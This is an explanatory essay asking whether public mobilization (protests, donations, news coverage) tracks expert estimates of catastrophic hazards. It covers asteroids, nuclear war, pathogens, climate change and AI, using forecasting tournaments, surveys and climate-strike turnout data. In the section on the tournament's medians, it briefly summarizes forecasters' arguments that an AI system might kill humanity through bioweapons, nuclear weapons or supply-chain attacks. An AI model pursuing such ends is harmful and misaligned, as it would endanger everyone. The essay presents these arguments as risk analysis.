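# Does public mobilization track the estimated size of catastrophic hazards?

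## What magnitude and mobilization mean, and how each is measured

Climate change, nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and artificial intelligence (AI) could each, on some expert accounts, kill people on an enormous scale, but some attract far more marches, donations and news coverage than others. Whether this effort matches experts' views of the danger depends a good deal on how one measures the danger and what one counts as effort.

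*The science of contemporary street protest* (Fisher, Andrews and colleagues, 2019) lists the Global Climate Strikes of 2019 among massive, many-city protests in the United States. Nobody has organized anything comparable about asteroids. *Defending Planet Earth* (National Research Council, 2010), a study of how to find and deflect dangerous objects in space, estimates that asteroids kill about 91 people a year worldwide, as a long-run average. A draft of the report's table also included a World Health Organization estimate of 150,000 deaths a year from climate change. The steering committee removed that row, partly because it thought no reliable estimate existed. Boslough (2010), a panel member, objected in *Minority Opinion* that policy makers needed the two figures side by side to set priorities.

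Comparing the two figures makes the public's priorities look about right. But 91 is a long-run average, since asteroids kill nobody in a typical year and a large one could kill billions. Neither 91 nor 150,000 measures how likely each hazard is to cause the very worst outcomes, which matters to someone who cares mostly about avoiding them.

### Four measures of magnitude

Magnitude means how large a hazard is by some stated measure. Four measures matter for comparing catastrophic hazards, and writers often switch between them without saying so.

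Deaths per year is the plainest: how many people a hazard kills in a year, whether officials record the individual deaths (shark attacks) or epidemiologists infer the cause (tobacco). Expected deaths also takes in what might happen. An analyst lists the possible events, multiplies the deaths each would cause by its chance of occurring in a given year, and adds up the results:

expected deaths per year = sum over events of (annual probability × deaths if it happens)

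Boslough (2019), in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*, gives the example of an impact that happens once in a million years and kills 100 million people. It adds an average of 100 deaths a year to the total, although in nearly every year it kills no one. The figure of 91 is a total of such averages.

A hazard can rank high on one of these measures and low on the other. Sharks kill between three and seven people a year, according to the National Research Council's table, and asteroids have no confirmed human victims, yet expected deaths are more than ten times higher for asteroids than for sharks. The committee warned that its table mixes different kinds of estimates, since the shark and earthquake figures extrapolate from past deaths, while the asteroid figure comes from a model with an assumed threshold for ecological collapse.

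Comparisons are even more error-prone when the units differ. *Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (2025) concludes that an asteroid wider than 140 meters is more likely to hit the Earth than a given person is to be struck by lightning. That may well be true, but it compares a chance for the whole planet with a chance for one person. It also leaves out how many people the asteroid would kill. In simulations that the National Research Council reviewed, three-quarters of impacts killed nobody because the asteroids landed in the ocean or on uninhabited land.

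The other two measures cover only extreme cases. A global catastrophe is an event in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. Extinction means the end of humanity or a fall in population below 5,000. Both definitions come from a forecasting tournament in which specialists and generalist forecasters gave probabilities for various dates. Karger, who co-authored the tournament, explains both questions in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. These thresholds discard a lot of information. A pandemic that killed 5% of humanity would meet neither threshold, and a war that killed one billion people out of eight would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction.

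Expected deaths already include those from extinction, but reporting the probability of extinction separately lets readers decide how much weight to give it, which is disputed. Boslough calls expected deaths a "flawed and confusing" proxy and thinks the arithmetic starts to fail at extinction. The human race is arguably worth more to itself than the sum of its members, and if that worth is infinite, any nonzero chance of losing it outweighs everything else. But he acknowledges that this conclusion would seem to justify wrecking the economy to prevent something that will almost certainly not happen in anyone's lifetime.

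These probabilities rest on much thinner evidence than a death count does. Human extinction has never happened, and according to Sandman's *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), only two events in history, both pandemics, have killed a tenth of the world's population. Sandman, a risk-communication consultant, describes how one such probability was misreported. The Stern Review, a British government study of the economics of climate change, had assumed a 0.1% annual chance of human extinction as an input to a model. The Global Priorities Project, a research group, then presented the number as an estimate, and *The Atlantic* told its readers that an extinction event was over five times likelier to kill them than a car accident was. Both later published corrections. Even a careful estimate can depend heavily on one assumption. In his 2010 dissent, Boslough cited models that gave a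 2% chance of climate catastrophe this century if the world could withstand up to 8°C of warming, and more than 20% if it could withstand only 4°C.

The four measures complicate the opening contrast. Climate change is killing people now, though few specialists expect it to cause human extinction. An asteroid five kilometers across would kill billions, but one hits Earth only about every 30 million years. Anyone who claims that the public worries about the wrong hazard therefore needs to specify which measure they are using.

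### Concern and mobilization

Mobilization means organized effort by the public against a hazard. Concern is the worry or policy support that people report in a survey, and it may not lead to action. Fisher and colleagues similarly distinguish opinion surveys, which show whether people support an idea, from protest, which helps signal how strongly they support it.

A person can be frightened of a hazard, think it improbable and still give it low priority. The political scientist Friedman argues in *Priorities for Preventive Action* that surveys about "worry" therefore measure neither how dangerous people think a risk is nor what they want the government to spend on it. He gives the example of terrorism. About half of Americans tell pollsters that they are very or somewhat worried about a family member dying in an attack, but most also say that an attack is unlikely in the short run, and few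 name terrorism as the country's most important problem. Even people who rank a hazard first may not mobilize, perhaps because, as Sandman suggests, they cannot think of anything they could do about it.

Mobilization has no single unit either. Protest and membership, advocacy funding, and media attention each capture part of it.

The Crowd Counting Consortium, a project of Harvard Kennedy School and the University of Connecticut, compiles reports of marches, rallies and similar actions in the United States, but leaves out fundraisers, teach-ins and town halls. When sources disagree about the size of a crowd, its researchers record a low and a high figure. Organizers have reason to exaggerate attendance, and officials may have reason to understate it. For the Women's March of January 2017, the low and high totals were about 3.3 million and 5.2 million.

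Organizers of a pro-Palestine march in London in November 2023 claimed 800,000 people attended, while the police said 300,000, according to *How accurate are crowd counts at large events?*, an explainer from the British fact-checking organization Full Fact. The usual way to check such claims goes back to Herbert Jacobs, a journalism professor at Berkeley in the 1960s. It involves measuring the area, estimating how many people stand on each square meter (one in a light crowd, about four in a packed one), and multiplying the two. This at least sets an upper limit on the crowd's size. When the organizer of London's "Unite the Kingdom" march in September 2025 claimed three million, the crowd researcher Milad Haghani calculated that even 300,000 people on that stretch of road would have meant more than ten per square meter, which is physically impossible. He estimated that 60,000 to 90,000 people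 attended.

Errors of this size may matter less than they seem to when comparing hazards. Biggs (2015), in *Size Matters*, suggests thinking in powers of ten. The US Park Police estimated that 400,000 people attended the Million Man March of 1995. On a base-10 logarithmic scale that is 5.6, compared with 6.0 for a million, and either figure makes the march one of the largest demonstrations in American history. Boston University researchers put attendance nearer 800,000, according to the Columbia Journalism Review, and Congress responded to the dispute by stopping the Park Service from publishing estimates. If one hazard draws millions of marchers and another draws hundreds, the choice of estimate hardly affects the comparison.

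Biggs makes the more basic objection that counting protests instead of protesters treats a vigil of ten people as equal to a march of a million. In police records for Washington, D.C., crowds of over 10,000 made up 1% of demonstrations but 69% of participants, so missing the small events has little effect on total turnout. This is probably not true for a young movement that has only small events, because the unreported ones could account for much of its turnout. News coverage does have gaps. Count Love, a volunteer project that searches local news sites nightly, at first found reports of only 54% of the protests that organizers had announced for one national day of action, though some of the rest may never have taken place.

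Membership figures include people who belong to a campaign but never march. They are harder to compare across organizations, since one may count only dues-paying members while another counts everyone on its mailing list.

**Advocacy funding** is the money that donors and foundations give to groups campaigning on a hazard. It does not include government spending, which can be large even where no movement exists. The US government spends over $100 billion a year on fighting terrorism, by Friedman's account, but officials who set such budgets may be responding to public pressure, a treaty or a few persuasive scientists. Some private donations don't fund advocacy either. The B612 Foundation hoped to raise $450 million for Sentinel, a space telescope to map hazardous asteroids, and fell far short, as Big Think reports. Even if it had succeeded, little of the money would have gone to advocacy.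 Totals can also mislead because one billionaire's grant may equal the small donations of a million people but is much weaker evidence of public support.

**Media attention** usually means the number of articles on a hazard, or its share of a set of articles. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares each cause's share of American deaths with its share of coverage in three large news outlets. The accompanying methods note (Acisu, 2025) shows how much judgment this count requires. The team wrote a list of keywords for each cause, searched an archive called Media Cloud, read the results and adjusted the terms. For example, "stroke" returned articles about golf, so they excluded golf. Some articles had several web addresses and were counted twice. The largest adjustment was to require repeated mentions, which excluded articles that mentioned a cause only in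 passing, such as an obituary that names cancer once. This often cut the number of articles by half or more. The share for COVID-19 shrank most, because so many stories about schools or the economy mentioned the pandemic in a single line.

Searches for articles about catastrophic hazards would have the same problem, and probably a worse one, because most articles containing "asteroid" or "artificial intelligence" may have nothing to do with mass death. Media attention also fits the definition of mobilization least well, since an editor can run a story about an asteroid's near miss even if no member of the public has organized anything.

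### Three readings of "track"

Suppose the measurements were perfect. There would still be three different things to mean by asking whether mobilization tracks magnitude.

One comparison is across hazards at a single time, to see whether larger hazards get more effort. The weak version requires only that hazards rank in the same order by size and by effort, while the strong version requires a hazard ten times as large to get ten times the effort. Our World in Data's comparison of shares applies the strong version, although its authors say they do not think a newspaper should meet it.

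Another approach is to follow one hazard over time and check whether effort rises and falls with the estimate. Estimates can change even when the physical hazard does not. In 1994 the planetary scientists Clark Chapman and David Morrison put expected asteroid deaths at about 3,000 a year. A 2003 NASA report, as recounted by the charity evaluator GiveWell, projected about 150 for 2008, and by 2010 the figure was 91. The estimate fell because astronomers had found most of the large asteroids and established that none of them was on course to hit Earth. Effort that works can also shrink the hazard it targets, so a low estimate alongside a long record of spending could be a sign of either waste or success.

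The remaining reading asks whether money and time go where a little more would do the most good. That depends on a problem's size, how hard it is to reduce, and its neglectedness, meaning how few resources it already receives. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, once multiplied probability by consequences to calculate roughly that reducing asteroid risk was worth $1 billion a year. That figure values the whole risk, not what the next dollar would achieve. Early spending achieved a lot because only about a thousand near-Earth objects are wider than a kilometer, and they are the brightest and easiest to find. The ones left are smaller, dimmer and far more numerous. Some large and familiar causes of death have been very cheap to fight. According to a 1994 chapter cited by Boslough, antibiotics at 25 cents a treatment could have prevented most of the 3.6 million pneumonia deaths a year.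 Effort could therefore match magnitude perfectly across hazards and still be badly placed by this standard if the cheap remedies for the biggest problems had already been used.

Two bodies of research suggest why mobilization does or doesn't track the size of a hazard. Researchers who study risk perception, many of them psychologists, try to explain why some dangers alarm people more than would be expected from their death tolls. They point to qualities such as dread (a sense that a risk is uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal) and to scope neglect, the habit of valuing a remedy about the same however many lives it saves. Researchers who study social movements, mostly sociologists and political scientists, try to explain when people who share a complaint act on it together. Collective action is difficult because people are tempted to free ride, or leave the work to others, and because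 it requires a political opportunity, such as a pending decision or a split among elites.

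## What experts estimate for each hazard

Checking whether mobilization tracks the size of hazards requires estimates that use the same definition and deadline for every hazard. Very few existed before 2022, and the best known were the philosopher Toby Ord's guesses, which he put in a table in his book *The Precipice* (2020). Other researchers had published figures for single hazards, but they defined the hazards too differently for anyone to compare the figures reliably. Karger told 80,000 Hours that definitions of AI risk ranged from AI annoying people to AI causing human extinction.

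Karger, an economist, is a research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to improve forecasts. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which set the definitions of global catastrophe and extinction given above so that all participants would estimate the same thing. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurately predicting things like elections and the price of gold a year or two ahead. The rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats, climate change or existential risk in general.

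### The tournament and its medians

From June to October, the forecasters worked through four stages. First, each person answered alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate teams, and everyone could revise their answers. In the third stage, the organizers combined the teams, so superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team read the other teams' conclusions and could revise its answers one last time. Participants wrote about five million words of explanation, and the organizers paid prizes to those whose comments their teammates found most useful.

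Rewarding accuracy was harder for the long-range questions, since few people care about a ten-dollar bonus payable in 2100. For these the organizers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Tetlock 2022) recommends it for questions whose answers will come too late to be useful. In theory, a participant who can't see the other answers does best by working out what a careful person would conclude. Karger and his colleagues tested this on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. They paid one group for accuracy, another for matching superforecasters' predictions, and a third for neither. The two rewarded groups did about equally well, and both beat the third. However, the organizers also asked tournament participants simply what they believed, without rewarding those answers.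 Their report mostly uses these unrewarded answers, and the medians that people usually quote come from them.

Hadshar, in a summary written with the organizers, gives these medians for 2100:

| Hazard | Forecasters | Global catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% |
| Pathogens | Superforecasters | 1.8% | 0.012% |
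| Natural, non-biological causes | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | Superforecasters | 9.05% | 1% |

Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a global catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing each extinction figure by the catastrophe figure beside it gives a rough estimate of the chance that a catastrophe would lead to extinction, which is about 18% for AI, less than 2% for nuclear weapons and less than 1% for pathogens. Superforecasters thought a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity would almost certainly leave survivors, but they were much less sure of that for an AI catastrophe of the same size.

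Participants disagreed about whether AI could kill everyone. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would gain little from the effort of killing them all. More worried participants listed several means, including bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that an AI system might need to succeed only once.

On these figures, a person who wants effort to be proportional to the chance of catastrophe would put nearly twice as much into preventing nuclear war as into AI safety. Someone who cares only about extinction would put five times as much into AI safety as into preventing nuclear war. Natural causes, which include asteroids, solar flares and other things outside human control, have the lowest estimates on both measures.

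The AI experts gave far higher estimates than the superforecasters. Nuclear specialists were also more worried about their own subject, putting extinction from nuclear war at about 0.5%, roughly seven times the superforecasters' figure. For extinction from natural causes, experts and superforecasters gave almost identical answers, about 0.004%. Karger takes this as evidence against a general bias among experts, such as exaggerating risks or handling small probabilities badly. He thinks the groups agreed because there is a geological record of events such as asteroid impacts. No such record exists for nuclear war between large arsenals or for advanced AI.

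The pathogen figures are less reliable than the others. The tournament's funders worried that questions about engineered diseases might spread dangerous ideas, so the organizers left them out and asked about pathogens in a single survey afterward. Those answers did not go through four months of debate, as the others did. Each pathogen figure in the table is also the sum of two medians, one for natural pathogens and one for engineered ones. For global catastrophe, these were 1% and 0.8% respectively. For extinction, engineered pathogens accounted for most of the total.

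### Climate change, the missing row

The tournament's organizers did not ask for the probability that climate change would cause a catastrophe or extinction. Climate experts had told them in pilot interviews that extinction was extremely unlikely, and the organizers judged that the harm would come too slowly to kill 10% of humanity within five years.

The five-year limit makes climate change look smaller than it might under other definitions. Warming could kill hundreds of millions of people over several decades without counting as a global catastrophe. If it helped start a nuclear war, forecasters would presumably count the deaths under nuclear weapons. The climate models that Boslough cited in his dissent don't account for these missing deaths, because they estimate the chance of passing a temperature limit, not the number of people killed.

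Ord put the chance that climate change causes an existential catastrophe by 2120 at about 0.1%, the same as for nuclear war. He defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which covers more than extinction, so his numbers should be somewhat higher than the tournament's. His guess for nuclear war is still close to the superforecasters' median for extinction. He gave 10% for AI and 3.3% for engineered pathogens. His pathogen estimate is over 300 times the superforecasters' figure, a gap that is probably too large for the broader definition to explain.

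John Halstead puts the climate risk lower still. His best guess for the indirect risk of existential catastrophe is about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000, according to *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change*. One reason he gives in *Climate change and longtermism* is that cleaner technology and climate policy have made the worst emissions scenario unlikely.

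*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) is less reassuring. It sees ample reason to suspect that warming could result in a global catastrophe, and calls the possibility of societal collapse or extinction "a dangerously underexplored topic". Part of its criticism is that researchers have concentrated on likelier outcomes and so know little about the extreme ones. That lack of knowledge doesn't show that the extreme outcomes are probable, and Kemp has said that extinction within the next century is highly unlikely.

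Halstead and Kemp therefore disagree less about extinction than about how reassuring current research is. Much of the public is far more pessimistic than either of them. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of young people around the world believe that climate change has doomed humanity. The word "existential" may explain some of this difference. In Gizmodo's *Is climate change an existential threat?*, the Cambridge researcher Kennedy Mbeva says that the term strictly means a threat to humanity as a whole. He prefers the term "catastrophic risk", which also covers harms that people can already see, such as rising seas that may soon erase some small island states.

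### AI in 2026

The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its AI figures are more out of date than the rest. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who replied put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labor, arrived by 2070. The experts' figures were 2% and 6%. Many forecasters now think AGI is likely to arrive by then. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the institute's panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If the panel does agree, experts expected that to happen around 2050 and superforecasters around 2047. The 2026 study defined AGI somewhat differently, but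 the higher, conditional figures may well be the better guide to what the 2022 forecasters would say today.

These later answers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also asks members of the public the same questions, asked about global catastrophe from May 19 to June 10, 2026, using the same threshold as the tournament. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, and matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks in the rapid one.

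In the rapid-progress scenario, the experts' median estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 15%. The institute also calculated the share of each expert's total risk estimate that came from AI. The median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and 30% in the slow one. Some panelists argued that AI is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If they are right, the rows of the table above overlap, since a pathogen engineered with AI's help could belong in two of them.

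Much depends on which scenario is closer to the truth. Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes an earlier wave of the survey, in which the average expert predicted that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. (The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after readers objected.) In spring 2026, the panel's experts and superforecasters both expected a larger effect on society than they had the previous summer, and the superforecasters' views changed most. Experts also predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On May 8, before that survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

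The panel also estimated the chance of a much smaller disaster, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. But the public seems to find human extinction from AI about as likely as experts do. In 2022, members of the public put the chance of it by 2100 at 2%, between the superforecasters' answer and the AI experts'.

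### Whether the estimates can serve as a yardstick

The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament hardly converged over four months of argument. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times as high. Karger suspects that even this movement may be partly due to the news at the time.

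In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried other people were. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues think the gap between long-run and short-run forecasts would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically. In their view, it makes more sense if people looked for support for what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where events were unlikely to prove them wrong.

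Some participants blamed the format, saying that they had too many questions and that anonymous comment threads were a poor place to change anyone's mind. The institute therefore tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half skeptical, who spent eight weeks on AI alone and talked on video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on it. At the start, the worried group put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the skeptics put it at 0.1%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, their forecasts in the final report were 20% and 0.12%. The participants also looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers might bring the two groups closer together. They expected the best one to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

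Much of the dispute between the skeptics and the worried group was about timing, which matters to people deciding whether to protest this year. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The skeptics put the chance of AI causing extinction or a similarly terrible outcome within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%.

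Track records might show whom to believe, and by 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that experts and superforecasters had been about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

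Across participants, accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range risk, so the Olympiad result doesn't show that the more worried group was right about AI in general. Individual forecasters were also no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. A different group did better on AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasters whose median predictions on tests of AI research skills were mostly on target, and three-quarters of them gave at least a 10% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly. So worried people can forecast AI progress well, at least over one year, though predicting test scores is a different task from predicting whether humanity survives.

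People may also be unable to express very small probabilities. After members of the public put the risk of extinction from AI at 2%, researchers showed them the odds of rare events, such as dying from lightning, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million. Some people seem to have picked the lowest number on the list, perhaps to mean "very unlikely". Nobody had tried this on the experts or superforecasters when Karger described it in 2024. They are more used to probabilities and would probably change their answers less, but even a 100-fold drop would lower the experts' estimate for AI extinction from 3% to 0.03%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who puts the risk at 10% to 20%, says anyone who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

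**The choice of experts** matters at least as much. The tournament took volunteers, and people who already find extinction plausible may be more likely to spend months discussing it. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that gives these risks high priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Selection may also have affected the superforecasters, since three told Karger they wouldn't take part because they thought the risks were negligible.

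Surveys of AI researchers avoid some of this by starting from a list of published authors. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, which implies that a minority gave very high figures. It also reports a median of around 50% for the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, who had chosen to attend.

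Leaders in AI safety fall in between. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, with answers from 5% to 95%. This group had largely built careers on the belief that the risk is serious. When Karanam and colleagues at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI, only 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, the most common answer.

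The 25% is a probability, while the 3% is the share of people who put one worry ahead of all others, so the two figures are compatible. A researcher could think extinction 5% likely and still worry more about fraud or lost jobs, which are already happening. Another 4% of the London sample named alignment and control, meaning the difficulty of keeping AI systems to human purposes, and many of them may have had a similar danger in mind. The survey does show that most AI researchers are not preoccupied with extinction, so the safety leaders can't speak for the field.

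Experts in the wider field may not know better, though. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts had little exposure to basic AI safety concepts, and that those who knew least about them were the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them.

Karger advises running any calculation with both the experts' and the superforecasters' figures to see whether the conclusion holds. The ranking of hazards holds up better under that test than the sizes of the estimates. Natural causes such as asteroids rank last among the tournament's hazards. AI ranks above nuclear war for extinction risk, whether the estimates come from superforecasters or from specialists in each subject. For global catastrophe, their order depends on whose AI figure one uses. The estimates are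 too rough to show that a movement is three times too large or too small for its hazard, but a thousandfold mismatch would be hard to attribute to that imprecision.

All of these estimates also include guesses about how people will respond. Some participants in the 2022 tournament gave low figures for AI partly because they expected regulation to work. On the 2026 panel, some doubted that a disaster would reach 10% of humanity because they expected governments to act after smaller ones. This makes the comparison with mobilization partly circular. If governments act only under public pressure, a forecaster who expects them to act is already assuming public mobilization, so the resulting low estimate doesn't show that mobilization is unnecessary.

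Experts' estimates can change a lot depending on how they assume society will respond. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI, using a much lower bar for catastrophe, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of reaching that bar by 2030 under business as usual, but only five if society adopted pragmatic safeguards. The institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, but this didn't count towards the forecast because the company had already released them.

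## Climate change: mass protest and large-scale funding

Millions of people joined climate protests in a single week in September 2019. Since then, the marches have shrunk to a small fraction of that size, while the planet has kept warming and foundations have more than doubled their climate giving. Mobilization has therefore risen with the hazard if measured by foundation funding, but not if measured by protest attendance.

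### The rise and decline of the climate strikes

The strikes grew out of an older movement. In Germany, many people protested against plans for new nuclear power stations after the oil crisis of the 1970s, according to Goethe-Institut's *The German Environmental Movement in Transition*. Campaigners have held global days of protest around United Nations climate summits since the 2000s, as de Moor, Uba and colleagues recount in *Protest for a future II* (2020).

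In August 2018 the Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg skipped school to sit outside her country's parliament. Students elsewhere copied her, and their campaign, Fridays for Future, held its first globally coordinated strike on March 15, 2019. Fleming (2019), in *From Sweden to India, school climate strikes have gone global*, put turnout at 1.5 million, while Fridays for Future lists 2.6 million. Extinction Rebellion, which began in Britain and blocked roads and bridges, rose to prominence at about the same time, as did the Sunrise Movement in the United States.

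Organizers asked adults to join the strikes of September 20 to 27, 2019. The campaign group 350.org reported 7.6 million participants and more than 6,100 events in 185 countries in its press release, *7.6 million people demand action after week of climate strikes* (2019). There seems to be no independent count of the whole week. *Global Climate Strike* (De la Garza, 2019) gives "hundreds of thousands", but *TIME* first published that article during the first day's marches. EBSCO's *September 2019 climate strikes* gives over six million, which may just be an earlier total from the organizers.

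The national figures on the strikes' own website, Global Climate Strike (2019), add up to about 6.9 million, and the list leaves out several countries. De Moor and colleagues provide a more independent check. Their research teams estimated that 19 demonstrations alone drew between 650,000 and 880,000 people in total. Some local comparisons suggest that the organizers' figures are too high. The researchers put the Vienna march at 30,000, but the organizers claimed 150,000 for Austria that day, which would mean that four times as many people marched in the rest of the country as at the main march in the capital. The headline total also counts twice anyone who marched on both Fridays. Still, halving that total to 3.8 million would lower it only from 6.9 to 6.6 on the powers-of-ten scale that Biggs recommends.

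Turnout then fell quickly. The table shows the largest strike that Fridays for Future lists for each year, beside a ranking of news coverage from the Media and Climate Change Observatory's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025). The Observatory has data on 22 years of news stories, starting in 2004.

| Year | Largest listed strike | Rank of news coverage among 22 years |
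|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.4 million (September 20) | 4th |
| 2020 | 0.33 million (September) | 8th |
| 2021 | 1.45 million (September) | 1st |
| 2022 | 0.71 million (March) | 2nd |
| 2023 | 0.47 million (March) | 3rd |
| 2024 | no figure | 7th |
| 2025 | no figure | 10th |

Fridays for Future relies on local organizers to report turnout. Its reporting rate was 60% for the largest strike of 2019 and 44% to 49% for the strikes listed for later years. That drop is far too small to explain a ninefold fall in turnout.

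Later figures come from single cities. A strike in Berlin before the February 2025 German election drew 2,000 to 3,000 people, compared with about 20,000 before the 2021 election, as Ribbeck reported in *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants* (2025). Police estimated that more than 7,000 people joined the largest march in Antalya, Turkey, during the UN climate summit there in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Thousands rally against COP31 as climate talks hit midpoint* (2026). A strike in Hamburg the day before that march drew 3,000, fewer than in earlier years, as Böhm reported in *Klimastreiks in Hamburg und Bremen* (2026).

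The hazard grew over the same period. Emissions dipped during the 2020 lockdowns, but carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that its concentration kept rising, and by 2025 it was the highest in 14 million years, according to the Media and Climate Change Observatory. The most recent years have been the hottest in almost 150 years of records. In September 2026 the movement's newsletter reported in *UN climate report spells disaster* (2026) that, according to two new UN reports, the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C was out of reach. The UN Environment Programme projects 2.8°C of warming by the end of the century, as Tageblatt's *Tausende mit Fridays for Future auf der Straße* (2026) notes.

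The summer of 2026 tested whether visible damage leads people to protest. DW's *In Germany record heat meets climate action fatigue* (2026) describes forest fires that forced whole villages to evacuate, a Rhine too low for loaded ships, and 12,500 heat-related deaths in Germany by mid-August. That month, a few hundred people protested outside the Chancellery in Berlin. The political scientist Sebastian Haunss told DW he was surprised that such a summer had not led to climate protests. Austria also had record heat, and News.at's *"Fridays For Future"-Klimastreik nach Rekordhitze* (2026) reports that organizers counted about 10,000 marchers in Vienna in October. That is a third of the researchers' estimate for 2019, and the real fall was probably larger because organizers tend to overcount.

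Smaller marches do not mean the movement has collapsed. *Structured Attenuation in Climate Activism From 2016 to Early 2026 Amid Repression* (2026) points to continuing lawsuits, local organizing and lobbying, and Haunss says many local groups now work largely out of public view. Nobody has a good count of that work, so it could have grown while the marches shrank.

### Donations and news coverage

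Donors kept funding climate work while turnout at marches fell. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion in 2024 for climate mitigation (limiting climate change rather than adapting to it). This was about 2.1% of the world's charitable giving, and the first time the share had passed 2%. For 2022, Beasley (2023) reported a range of $7.8 billion to $12.8 billion from the same series.

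Foundations gave $6 billion of the 2024 total, according to ClimateWorks' president, Helen Mountford, in a conversation on the Packard Foundation's website. The rest came from individuals, whose gifts are presumably harder to trace, which would explain the wide range. Menon and Dooley (2026) report in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* that foundation giving was 30% higher than in 2023 and more than double that of 2020. Early signs suggest climate giving held steady or rose again in 2025.

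Much of this money does not pay for advocacy. The best-funded sector is clean electricity, at $840 million, and one of Mountford's examples of what philanthropy achieves is a project in India that pooled orders for efficient fans and tripled their market share. Foundations therefore gave at most $6 billion to campaigns against climate change, and possibly much less.

News coverage has followed neither the marches nor the donations. It peaked in 2021, two years after the largest strikes, and by 2025 it had fallen 38%, to below its 2007 level. In the observatory's review, several people guess at what caused the peaks. Anthony Watts, a right-wing blogger, attributes the 2007 peak to Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2009 peak to the leak of climate scientists' emails known as Climategate, and the 2021 peak to President Biden's environmental program. The Copenhagen climate summit also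 took place in late 2009 and probably contributed at least as much as the emails. Watts sees earlier spikes around the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the body through which governments commission reviews of climate science.

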